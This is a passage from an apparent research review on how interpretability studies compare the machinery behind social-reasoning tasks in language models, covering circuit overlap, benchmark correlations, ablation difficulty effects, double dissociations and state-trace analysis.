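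The median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was 11%. It was 15% when both tasks concerned the form of language and 11% when both concerned its use, hardly different from the 11% when one task concerned form and the other use. The circuits for recalling a country's capital and for recalling which country a capital belongs to overlapped by 43%.

The group with the next highest overlap is the most relevant to binding. Its three tasks are working out who received a bottle of milk when John and Mary went to the store and John gave it to someone, naming the colour of one of several objects, and naming the object in a given box. All three require the model to keep track of which thing goes with which, and their circuits overlapped by 27% on average. Since only the first task involves people, this suggests a binding mechanism that isn't specific to them.

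But two circuits can have many connections in common without being able to do the same work. To test this, Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated its cross-task faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_\varnothing$ is its performance when every connection carries values from the altered prompt, and $m_C$ is its performance when only the borrowed circuit keeps its original values. If performance is measured by logit difference, with $m$ = 4, $m_\varnothing$ = −4 and $m_C$ = −3.2, then $F$ = 0.8/8 = 0.1, so the circuit restores a tenth of the performance lost when every connection is altered.

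On this measure, the three binding tasks no longer formed a clear group, but the two types of task did separate. The median was 0.11 between tasks on form and 0.14 between tasks on use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit of one type ran a task of the other. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree. A circuit often works like a chain, so a borrowed circuit with nine of the ten links a task needs may still fail despite the high overlap. Two circuits may also share only a few connections, but those few may account for most of the circuits' performance. A study of social tasks would need to measure both overlap and faithfulness.

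Differences in circuit size also complicate the comparison. The smallest circuit, for agreement between subject and verb, used 0.71% of the model's connections, while the circuit for colours used 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 24% (0.71/3.00). Han and colleagues avoid this problem by using a list of the same length for every task, but that length may be too short for one task and too long for another.

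In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied attention heads, which Han and colleagues leave out, by comparing the milk task with the colour task in GPT-2 Medium. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, others use this to direct attention, and "mover" heads copy the answer from the text. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) were in both.

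An intervention gives much stronger evidence than a count of shared heads that these heads do the same job in both tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, three "inhibition" heads stop the mover heads from copying the wrong name in the milk task, but they spread their attention over all the colours in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads, and a fourth that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the milk circuit. The researchers had to know the right answers to do this, so it isn't a way to improve the model.

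They also analysed two less similar tasks, choosing an end year later than a given start year and naming a capital city. The circuits for these tasks shared 17% to 25% of their components with the other two circuits. Those percentages are shares of one circuit's components, whereas the 78% is a share of all the components in either circuit. Calculated the same way as the 78%, the overlap is about 7% to 10%.

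| Study | Parts compared | Related tasks | Less related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Top 0.1% of MLP neurons | 12.9% within a domain; 8.6% among social tasks | 3.0% |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections in a circuit | 43% for capitals and countries; 27% among the binding tasks | 11% |
| Merullo and colleagues | Mostly attention heads | 78% for the milk and colour tasks | About 7–10% |

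The percentages in different rows don't measure the same thing, because the parts differ and so does the number each study counts. Within each row, some tasks that seem unrelated share far more than random selection would give, and closely related tasks share several times more than that. The social tasks share just under three times as much as unrelated tasks. The binding tasks in the second row share about two and a half times the median, and the milk and colour tasks in the third share about eight times as much as the less similar ones.

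Larger models may show less overlap even when they solve two tasks in the same way. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the most direct influence on the output in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the milk task played the same role in the colour task, four of them as mover heads, despite being outside the top ten there. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more paths to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to use the same one.

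Han and colleagues' smallest model is about 15 times the size of GPT-2 XL. A model of that size could carry out the same steps for a belief question and a goal question even if the two had few important neurons in common.

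## How accuracy on social tasks varies across models

Accuracy is the easiest evidence to collect, because measuring it requires no access to a model's activations. If two tasks depend on the same machinery, a model that is good at one should tend to be good at the other, so scores on the two tasks should correlate across models. Psychologists have applied this reasoning to people and found that scores on different theory-of-mind tests mostly do not correlate. Models' scores do correlate, but this could be because models vary widely in size and general ability, which raise scores on nearly every task.

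### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Suppose that scores on tasks $A$ and $B$ both depend on a model's general ability $g$, and that whatever else affects one task has nothing to do with the other. The correlation between the tasks is then

$$r_{AB} = r_{Ag}\, r_{Bg}$$

Two tasks that share no machinery specific to social reasoning will still correlate at 0.67 across models if each correlates with general ability at 0.82.

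Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how much size matters for one task. They gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages based on the false-belief test, in which the character either misses the object's move or sees it. Each passage breaks off at a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations:

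$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end})$$

A positive value is right if John missed the move, and a negative value is right if he saw it, so guessing gives 50%.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds reliably shifted in the right direction depending on what John had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who completed the same passages. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 percentage points to accuracy. Neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a clear effect once the researchers controlled for model size.

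At that rate, a model with 72 billion parameters would score about 17 points higher than one with half a billion. If understanding irony or indirect requests improves with size at a similar rate, the two abilities will correlate across models of different sizes even if they have nothing else in common.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics in 48 models

Before their ablation experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the accuracy of 48 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The models' average scores in the two domains correlated at 0.68, so scores in one domain account for about 46% of the variation in the other. Larger models and fine-tuned models scored higher.

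The researchers also tested whether a dataset's domain helps predict a model's accuracy on it. They found no clear difference between the domains (−0.03, 95% interval −0.74 to 0.67) and count this as support for shared machinery. But the interval is very wide. If the units are log-odds, a difference of 0.7 would raise a score of 60% to 75%. Equal difficulty would also be weak evidence of shared machinery, since two unrelated tasks can be equally hard.

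Their comparison with general language ability is more useful because it tries to rule out that ability as the explanation for the link between theory of mind and pragmatics. They predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it was fine-tuned, and either its theory of mind score or its general language score. Predictions were significantly better with the theory of mind score.

The language score was a weak comparison, though. It came from two benchmarks, one on grammar and one on whether a sentence follows from another, while the theory-of-mind score averaged 22 datasets and so contained less noise. The theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets also share a format, a short scene followed by answer options, so any model that handles this format well will score higher on both. Some of their content is also similar, since the theory-of-mind set includes recognising tactless remarks,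 which ATOMS classes partly as non-literal communication. A fairer comparison would use an equally large set of questions about short passages with no people in them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues labelled each theory-of-mind dataset with the ATOMS categories it draws on, and tried all 128 combinations of the seven labels as predictors of accuracy. The best combination contained intentions, desires, emotions, percepts and non-literal communication. The worst combinations all lacked percepts, so this label seems to add the most information.

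This result may reflect which benchmarks carry the percepts label rather than a distinct ability for perspective taking. Ten datasets carry the label, and seven of them come from OpenToM. All ten are also labeled for beliefs. ToMi has no percepts label, although its questions depend just as much on who saw an object move. For three of the ten datasets, a model had to get both versions of an item right, which lowers the score expected from guessing. Any label that separates easy datasets from hard ones will improve the predictions, whatever the reason for the difference. The analysis also provides almost no evidence about knowledge, since only one dataset carries that label.

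### Seeing, knowing and believing

Several studies have found that models handle one social task much better than another. In *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), Jung and colleagues annotated two existing benchmarks, ToMi and FanToM, with what each character perceives. According to the summary in *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), models could identify who had perceived an event but still struggled to infer the beliefs that follow from it.

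That gap does not require separate machinery. To answer a question about what Anna believes, a model must work out what she saw and then take a further step. If it gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second right 80% of the time, it will answer 72% of belief questions correctly, even if both steps use the same record of Anna.

Later results do not show a stable gap in this direction. Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list the beliefs that matter in each of 895 stories, together with who holds them. The best model's F1 score, which combines how many of its listed beliefs were right with how many of the right ones it found, was 61.6%. When models only had to label beliefs they had been given, the best accuracy was 86%, and they had the most trouble deciding whether information was private, shared or public. That requires tracking who has access to what, which is close to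 what the earlier models did relatively well. The reference answers come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers selected using 21 human-annotated stories, so low scores on the listing task may partly reflect disagreement with that model about which beliefs are worth listing.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between abilities. The researchers turned 46 tasks, most of them from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released from July 2023 to late 2025. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They asked each question five times with the options in different orders, and told the models to answer without explaining their reasoning. Overall accuracy rose from 45–55% for Llama-2 models to over 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

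Most scores on emotion, desire and non-literal communication were between 80% and 95%, but the median on percepts was about 20%. That is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that something in the questions draws models to a particular wrong answer. Scores on belief and knowledge varied widely between models.

The percepts category tests a different kind of perspective taking from the story of the key. One of its two tasks is to identify which picture someone sees on the far side of an object. The other is to work out how an arrangement of objects looks from another position, which requires mental rotation. A model could fail both and still correctly infer that Anna missed the move because she had left the room. The category also has less variety than a reader might expect from 500 questions. GPT-5.1, which drafted most of the benchmark, could not write usable new items for the rotation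 task, so the researchers made all 300 by putting new nouns into five templates.

A task closer to knowledge attribution asks what characters know given what they could perceive. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions. Children usually master the knowledge task first. Tong and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models rely on patterns in language rather than developing as people do.

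Scores also vary greatly within each ability. Among the desire tasks, average accuracy was about 95% on one and 60% on another. Among the knowledge tasks, it was over 70% for judging what a reader already knows, but about 50% for predicting what mistake someone would make because they lack one of their senses. The questions about missing senses were also hard for people. Two annotators agreed on only 71% of them before the researchers revised the set. An average for "knowledge" therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes, and a 20-point gap between two abilities does not necessarily mean that the model processes them differently.

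### A game with a teammate and an opponent

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tests several abilities in the same models, using nearly identical stories. The study tested 28 models on a text game in which the model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. Players enter and leave a room while others put objects into containers, and the text then states who must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone what is in the container, tell someone, or pass. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, and passing carries none.

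The game has four conditions. The first concerns what the model's teammate, B, knows. The model should tell B the contents if B missed a change, and pass if B is still in the room and saw everything. The second concerns what B believes. B has always left the room in this condition, and the model should tell B the contents only if B's belief about them is now false. The third concerns intentions, and the model should help B but not opponents. The fourth concerns the model's own knowledge. If the model left the room while others stayed, it should ask B, since the others could have changed the contents.

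The table gives the accuracy of seven of the more capable models when they had to choose an action without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Teammate's knowledge | Teammate's belief | Intention: teammate or opponent | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98% | 98% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 53% | 47% | 50% |
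| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 57% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 77% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83% | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Average | 89% | 64% | 61% | 53% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Perspective taking has no column because it is part of every condition, since what players know depends on what happened while they were in the room. Ackerman writes that, without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks, but GPT-4o's score of 90% on the teammate's knowledge contradicts this.

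A single crude rule could produce the gap between knowledge and belief, so the gap does not by itself show two separate abilities. A model that told B the contents whenever B had left the room would score 100% on the teammate's knowledge but 50% on the teammate's belief, where B has left in every story. Most of the models score close to this pattern, and Ackerman found that models that cannot reason before answering tend to tell the teammate the answer even when the teammate already has it.

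The score for intention also depends on another ability, because in two of the ten story types the model has to notice that it lacks information and ask B. A model that never asks can get at most 80% if all types count equally, and GPT-5.2-chat got 78%. The condition's rules also state who is on which side, so the model doesn't have to infer a goal from behaviour, as a reader does to work out why Ben moved the key.

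Ackerman checked whether the models failed to track the players' states or failed to act on them. Average accuracy on the teammate's belief rose from 64% to 97% when the models got a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. Six of the models also answered direct questions about the original stories. They named the object that B falsely believed to be in the container 99.7% of the time, but averaged only 65% when they had to act on B's belief. Changing the form of the task can change a "belief" score by about 35 points, which is more than the gap between knowledge and belief in the table. The direct question takes less work because the model does not have to compare B's belief with the real contents.

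Some results suggest that the better models track mental states. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect, while adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered accuracy. In one such story, objects move while a player, B, is away, so that B's belief becomes false and then true again. This story comes closer to testing belief updating than most tests do, though B never gets new evidence.

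Results were most distinctive in the condition testing the model's own knowledge, where five of the seven models scored exactly 50%, as they would by passing every time. Among models that could not reason before answering, scores in the other conditions generally correlated with one another, but none correlated with scores for own knowledge. However, nearly all the capable models were at chance on own knowledge, so there was little real variation to correlate. With reasoning, some models reached human-level accuracy on their own knowledge, and the difference in the correlations largely disappeared.

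Direct questions give better evidence of a selective deficit. The six models were right 95% of the time when asked whether B knew for certain what was in the container, but 61.5% of the time when asked the same about themselves.

Even so, the two questions differ in what the story includes as well as in whom they are about. The story describes the changes that B missed but not those that the model's own character missed, because it tells only what that character sees. To answer correctly about its own character, the model has to realise that something may have happened which the text leaves out. The difficulty may therefore lie in reasoning about missing information rather than in representing oneself. A test could separate the two explanations by telling the story from B's point of view, leaving out whatever B did not see, and then asking whether B knows the contents.

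## Comparing tasks that differ in difficulty

Models do much better on some social tasks than on others, which affects any comparison of how much an ablation lowers accuracy on each. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about what Anna knows and 73% of questions about why Ben moved the key. Disabling some units lowers its accuracy by 7 points on the knowledge questions and 23 points on the intention questions. A component that contributes equally to both tasks could produce the same losses, so the larger drop on intention questions is not enough to show that the units specialise in intentions.

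### One component, unequal losses

Suppose each question has two options, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. The model then gives the right option the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If the model always picks the more probable option, its accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. The formula then gives the accuracy over many questions, provided their margins follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution centered on $m$ with a scale of 1.

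Suppose the average margin is 3 on the knowledge questions and 1 on the intention questions, and one shared component adds 1 to both. Ablating it lowers the knowledge margin from 3 to 2 and the accuracy from 95.3% to 88.1%. The intention margin falls from 1 to 0 and the accuracy from 73.1% to 50%, which is chance. Accuracy falls less on the knowledge questions because most of them had a margin above 1, so the model still answers them correctly after the ablation.

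The same loss of one logit looks very different depending on where a task starts.

| Margin before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 |

A ceiling effect hides the loss in the top row, and a floor effect limits it in the bottom row. A task at 55% can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance, so it looks unaffected even if it depends entirely on the component. Tasks of medium difficulty lose the most, so they are the most likely to look as if they have their own machinery.

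Chance is the floor for accuracy only if the ablation removes support for the right answer without favouring the wrong one. Han and colleagues usually replaced a neuron's value with the one from the altered question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so accuracy can fall well below chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating neurons from one social task this way lowered accuracy on the others by 5.6 points, but replacing their values with averages or zeros lowered it by less than 2 points.

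### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare patients with brain damage. They say that a patient who performs much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives the example of KT, who could read every regular and invented word but only 47% of irregular words.

KT may have lost a part of the brain that handles irregular words, or irregular words may just be harder, so that damage to a single reading system affects them first. KT's scores are consistent with both explanations, just as the losses of 7 and 23 points could occur in a model with or without separate machinery for intentions.

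Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. KT and WB together form a double dissociation, which is stronger evidence than a single one because a fixed order of difficulty cannot explain both patients. Invented words would have to be easier than irregular words for KT and harder for WB.

Differences in difficulty can still produce a weaker kind of double dissociation, for example if researchers ablate a small part of the shared component in one experiment and all of it in another.

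| | Knowledge | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Light ablation (up to one logit) | 88.1% (−7.2) | 50.0% (−23.1) |
| Heavy ablation (up to three logits) | 50.0% (−45.3) | 50.0% (−23.1) |

The light ablation harms intention more and the heavy one harms knowledge more, although both act on the same component. Neuropsychologists call such patterns resource artefacts, and Tim Shallice described them in 1988. Bullinaria explains that two tasks can depend on a single resource in different ways, so the amount a patient has left determines which task they do better.

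A sign of the artefact is that the heavy ablation leaves the model no better than the light one does on either task. In a crossover double dissociation, by contrast, each ablation leaves the model better at one of the tasks than the other ablation does. KT and WB show such a crossover, since KT was better than WB at invented words but worse at real ones.

Dunn and Kirsner worked out what such patterns imply. Suppose a single process with efficiency $p$ determines the scores on both tasks:

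$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p)$$

If each function only rises or only falls with $p$, the two scores must always move in the same direction or always in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner therefore looked for a reversed association, which a single process cannot produce: both scores rise between one pair of conditions, but one rises and the other falls between another pair. If damage to the process can only lower both scores, a crossover alone rules out a single process.

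Ablations in language models do not always meet that condition. Wu and colleagues, for example, raised one model's accuracy on a false-belief task by disturbing its weights. An ablation can remove a bias towards the wrong answer as well as information about the right one.

A reversed association also does not show that the two processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* gives a counterexample in which the second process depends entirely on the first. If $t_1 = p_1 + p_2$ and $p_2 = -p_1^2$, then $t_1 = p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Adding a second task that rises steadily with $p_1$ would produce the reversed association. The pattern implies independent processes only if all three functions rise.

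### Double dissociations without separate modules

Even a genuine crossover does not require a separate module for each task. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a neural network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. It drew on two human patients, CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

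The network learned to get from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings through a layer of hidden units, and a set of "clean-up" units then corrected the meaning. Removing connections between the spelling and the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words, even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up connections helped them more and they depended less on the direct route from the spelling.

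A language model could show the same pattern on social tasks. Suppose belief questions depend mostly on attention heads that fetch a stored word, and intention questions depend mostly on MLP layers that supply general knowledge about why people act. Disabling the heads would mainly harm answers to belief questions, and disabling the MLP layers would mainly harm answers to intention questions, even if both tasks used the same record of Anna and Ben. This is a realistic possibility, because *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged attention and MLP layers in several models and found reliable functional differences between the two types of layer.

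Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". The two places in the network contribute to abstract and concrete words to different degrees, and anyone who calls them modules can keep the traditional inference. The label matters little for the question of shared machinery. The double dissociation does not show that one place serves only abstract words and the other only concrete ones.

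Bullinaria's own simulations produced a crossover in a network whose processing was spread over all its units. The network had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, and learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 that did not. Following a rule and appearing often in training both make an item more resistant to damage. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, these two advantages roughly balanced. Light damage then mostly affected the regular items, while heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections also impaired performance at different rates, so certain amounts of damage produced a full crossover. Bullinaria admits that this needs careful balancing, but points out that frequency and irregularity are correlated in real languages.

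Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose researchers try 100 random ablations that on average harm two tasks equally, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the difference. The most extreme ablation in each direction will typically harm one task about 7.5 points more than the other. If the researchers reported only those two ablations, they would seem to have found two modules. Plaut raised a related concern about studies of single patients, because lesions of the same size had varied effects in his network.

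Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers need to judge each case on its merits using other evidence. Such evidence is easier to get for language models, because researchers can repeat an ablation, vary its size and examine what information the disabled parts carry.

### Plotting one task against another

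State-trace analysis uses many interventions instead of two and plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each intervention. *State-trace analysis*, which applies the method to an artificial neural network, explains that researchers usually take a single curve as evidence for one process and several curves as evidence for more than one. Newell and Dunn (2008) recommend the method in *Dimensions in data* because they consider the usual reasoning from dissociations flawed.

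The shared component from the example gives the first four points below.

| Intervention | Knowledge | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Shared component, half a logit | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| Shared component, one logit | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Shared component, two logits | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| A different component | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The first four points lie on one curve that never slopes downwards, even though the intention task's score falls more at first. The method assumes only that a greater loss of logits never raises either score. Unequal difficulty changes the curve's shape without creating a second curve.

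The last point cannot lie on the same curve because it has a lower knowledge score but a higher intention score than the one-logit ablation. The two interventions must therefore differ in more than strength.

Points that leave the curve would not show that the tasks have separate circuits. Dunn agrees with critics that state-trace analysis cannot distinguish one system with several adjustable parts from several systems. For example, a lookback matches a pointer with an address and then copies the payload. If one ablation damaged the matching and another damaged the copying, and the tasks differed in how sensitive they were to each, the points could leave the curve even though both tasks used the same lookback.

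A single curve also has more than one possible explanation. Any damage that makes the model worse at understanding text will lower both scores, and many ablations of this kind could put all the points on one curve. The plot would then provide no evidence about a record for agents. Points near the ceiling or floor are also uninformative, because the score on one of the tasks can barely change.

The plot also needs precise scores. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so points that truly follow a curve could easily look scattered. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

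Data for such plots may already exist. Han and colleagues ran 2,070 ablations across pairs of tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B passed their accuracy threshold on all 46 tasks. Plotting its score on the belief task against its score on the goal task would give 44 points, one for ablating the neurons of each remaining task. If the points for arithmetic and physics neurons lay on one curve and the points for social neurons lay off it, general damage could not easily explain the difference.

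### What makes a task hard

A question can be difficult in several ways, and each can involve machinery that has nothing to do with agents. A good comparison for a social question therefore needs a non-social question that is hard in the same way.

| What makes the question hard | Extra machinery it may need | A non-social counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A longer story | Attention over long distances | An object that moves early in an equally long text |
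| More characters | Keeping more labels apart | The same number of boxes |
| More steps of inference | Keeping intermediate results | A chain of physical causes |
| Deeper nesting | Parsing clauses within clauses | A photograph of a painting of a cup |
| An unusual answer format | Linking a letter or number to an option | The same format with questions about objects |
| An unfamiliar plot | Working out what memory cannot supply | An equally rare plot about objects |

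An ablation can lower accuracy more on tasks that require more steps of inference. Suppose each step works 95% of the time in the intact model and 90% after an ablation, and the answer is right only if every step works. Accuracy falls by 5 points on a one-step question, but by about 16 points on a four-step question, from 81% to 66%. The four-step task would seem to depend more on the ablated part, although the ablation affects each step equally.

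The difficulty added by nesting varies between models. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models got worse with every additional level of belief, and another in which GPT-4 did better than people at six levels. A question that is hard for one model may therefore be at ceiling for another, and giving two tasks the same number of levels would not equalize their margins.

Making a familiar test harder can change what it measures. Researchers often alter a false-belief story so that a memorised answer no longer works, for example by making a container transparent. To answer correctly, the model then has to know that people can see through the container. Hu and colleagues warn that such changes may shift a test from theory of mind towards general reasoning. An ablation that harmed performance only on the altered version might have damaged knowledge about materials rather than social reasoning.

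Familiarity with test items, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is. Hu and colleagues also describe "training away", in which developers update a model on new test items, so that it seems more sophisticated although its underlying computations haven't changed. GPT-4 has scored 100% on stories that neuroscientists use to locate theory of mind in the brain. In Bullinaria's networks, the items learned earliest and best were also the last to fail under damage, because their outputs started furthest from the threshold for a correct answer. For the same reason, a model might still answer a well-known false-belief story correctly after an ablation but fail a new story that needs the same reasoning.

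Trying to equalise accuracy across tasks can introduce a new difference between them. Han and colleagues put two solved examples in most of their physics prompts because the models did too poorly without them. The examples made the tasks easier, but they also let the models copy a pattern from the prompt, which was not possible in most of the social and language tasks.

### Remedies and their limits

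The most direct remedy is to compare questions on which the intact model has the same margin. Keeping only the questions it answers correctly is not enough. In the original example, that would raise the starting accuracy to 100% on both tasks, but reducing every margin by one logit would still reverse 7.5% of the knowledge answers and 31.6% of the intention answers, because the margins on the remaining intention questions would be smaller.

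Matching on margin also makes the questions less typical. Intention questions with a margin of 3 may be the ones where the text states why Ben moved the key, whereas a typical intention question leaves the reader to infer it. The matched set would then leave out the inference the researchers wanted to study. Margins also vary with wording, so a question chosen for its high margin may have a lower one when rephrased. Measuring the margin again with new wording would show whether it does.

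Reporting logit differences solves the problem in the worked example, because both tasks lose exactly one logit, but it does not put every pair of tasks on a common scale. If the model gives the same record of Anna twice as much weight on one task, ablating that record lowers that task's logit difference by twice as much. Normalisation also changes the remaining units when an ablation removes one. Researchers still need to report accuracy, because losing one logit from a margin of 5 changes almost no answers.

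The log-odds of a score are a poor substitute for the model's logits. The two agree in the example only because the margins have a scale of 1. If the margins on one task were spread twice as widely, lowering them by one logit would lower the log-odds of accuracy on that task by only half a unit. A regression on right and wrong answers reduces ceiling effects but cannot recover the margins.

Graded ablation disables increasing shares of the neurons linked to a task and measures the loss at each level. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 0.05% of neurons for a task lowered scores by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points in other domains. Disabling the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The loss within the domain was therefore about 13 times as large as the loss outside it at the lowest level, but 2.6 times as large at the highest. Neither ratio is the true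 degree of specialisation, and a study that tested only one level would have reported a ratio that depended on that choice. Testing several levels still doesn't make tasks fully comparable, because disabling 1,000 neurons for one task does not necessarily do the same amount of damage as disabling 1,000 for another.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating a model's core parameters made it extremely bad at predicting text, so a loss on any measure might have come from general damage. To make ablations comparable, the paper recommends graded doses, along with controls that remove other parameters until general language performance has fallen by the same amount. For social tasks, researchers could disable random units until the model predicts ordinary text as badly as it does without the belief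 units, and then compare its answers about Anna under the two ablations. This would remove the effect of general damage, but it would not make the knowledge and intention questions equally hard.

Another remedy divides each loss by the task's range above chance:

$$D = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - c}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. A task that falls from 55% to 50% now has a loss of 100%, so it no longer looks spared. But the worked example gets worse. The knowledge task loses 16% of its range and the intention task loses 100%, so a gap of about threefold in raw points becomes a gap of more than sixfold. Small ranges also make the result unstable. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score of 55% is 2.2 points, which is 44% of the range.

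Steele, Wen and Han's transfer scores and Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness scores also divide by a task's own range, so they too are unstable when that range is small.

Testing whether the extra machinery used for social questions concerns agents requires a control made of equally hard questions about objects. The best-known example is the false-photograph story, but it and the false-belief story may not be equally hard for a language model, even if they are for people. Two tasks with equal accuracy can also be hard for different reasons, such as a long story in one and an odd answer format in the other. The control therefore has to match the social task in both the amount and the source of difficulty, which probably means writing the pairs together.

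### Recent work on lesions

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines modularity as a double dissociation between subspaces, in which ablating each subspace impairs a different computation and preserves the other. The paper does not use social tasks.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and task A depends on $h_1 + h_2$ while task B depends on $h_1 - h_2$. Disabling either neuron halves the signal for each task and mixes in the other, so the tasks seem to rely on the same machinery. But removing the direction $(1, 1)$ destroys the signal for A and leaves B intact, and removing $(1, -1)$ does the opposite. Studies that ablate single units could therefore miss separate subspaces for knowledge and intention. Whether subspaces count as separate still depends on what counts as "preserving" a computation. If the model normally favors the correct answer by a wide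 margin, it can keep answering correctly after losing much of the signal for a task, which makes the computation look preserved.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares lesions found on two tasks, called Cinderella and sandwich. Each lesion is a set of attention heads whose removal makes a classifier judge the model's answers on that task to show a particular impairment, such as aphasia. The lesions for the two tasks often shared more heads than expected by chance. Seven pairs of lesions shared heads, but disabling only those heads never produced the impairment on either task. Only one of the 18 lesions produced the impairment on both tasks.

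Difficulty may contribute to this result. A lesion counts as successful when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.5, so one that succeeded on the first task but reached 0.49 on the second would count as specific to the first. Disabling more heads step by step on both tasks would show how close each lesion came to the threshold. Even so, the result agrees with Hanna and colleagues' finding that overlap and function do not always correspond.

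### What the main studies controlled for

None of the studies of social tasks matched questions on their margins, and they differ in what else they did about difficulty.

| Study | How it measured effects | What helps with difficulty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaa and colleagues | Change in accuracy | Random and low-ranked control units | Starting accuracy, and the effect of other doses |
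| Han and colleagues | Drop in accuracy | A minimum accuracy for every task, similar averages across domains, several doses in one model | Differences in margin between tasks |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Regression estimates | Datasets that the intact model answers above chance, and tests with boxes and analogies | Whether those tests are equally hard |
| Steele, Wen and Han | Transfer scores | Scaling by the effect on the original task, and random subspaces | Differences in margin between the contexts |

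Jamaa and colleagues have the most direct evidence that difficulty matters. They found the arithmetic units linked to large drops in accuracy on belief questions by comparing hard sums with easy ones, so those units may respond to how hard a problem is, whatever its subject. But because the paper reports raw changes in accuracy, its comparisons between benchmarks cannot show which kind of question depends more on these units.

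Han and colleagues came closest to balancing difficulty. Average accuracy in the four domains ranged from 81% to 85%, with social reasoning at 83%, although elsewhere the paper gives 77%. Similar averages make ceiling and floor effects a less likely explanation for the separation between domains, but they don't explain why ablating one task's neurons harmed the other tasks in its domain so much less for social tasks than for formal ones. The social tasks may share less machinery, or the models may prefer the right answer by a wider margin on them. "Ali just won the competition" leaves little doubt that Ali feels joyful, whereas a sum has many wrong answers close to the right one. The researchers already compute the logit difference for every pair of prompts to rank the neurons, so reporting it before and after each ablation would help distinguish these explanations.
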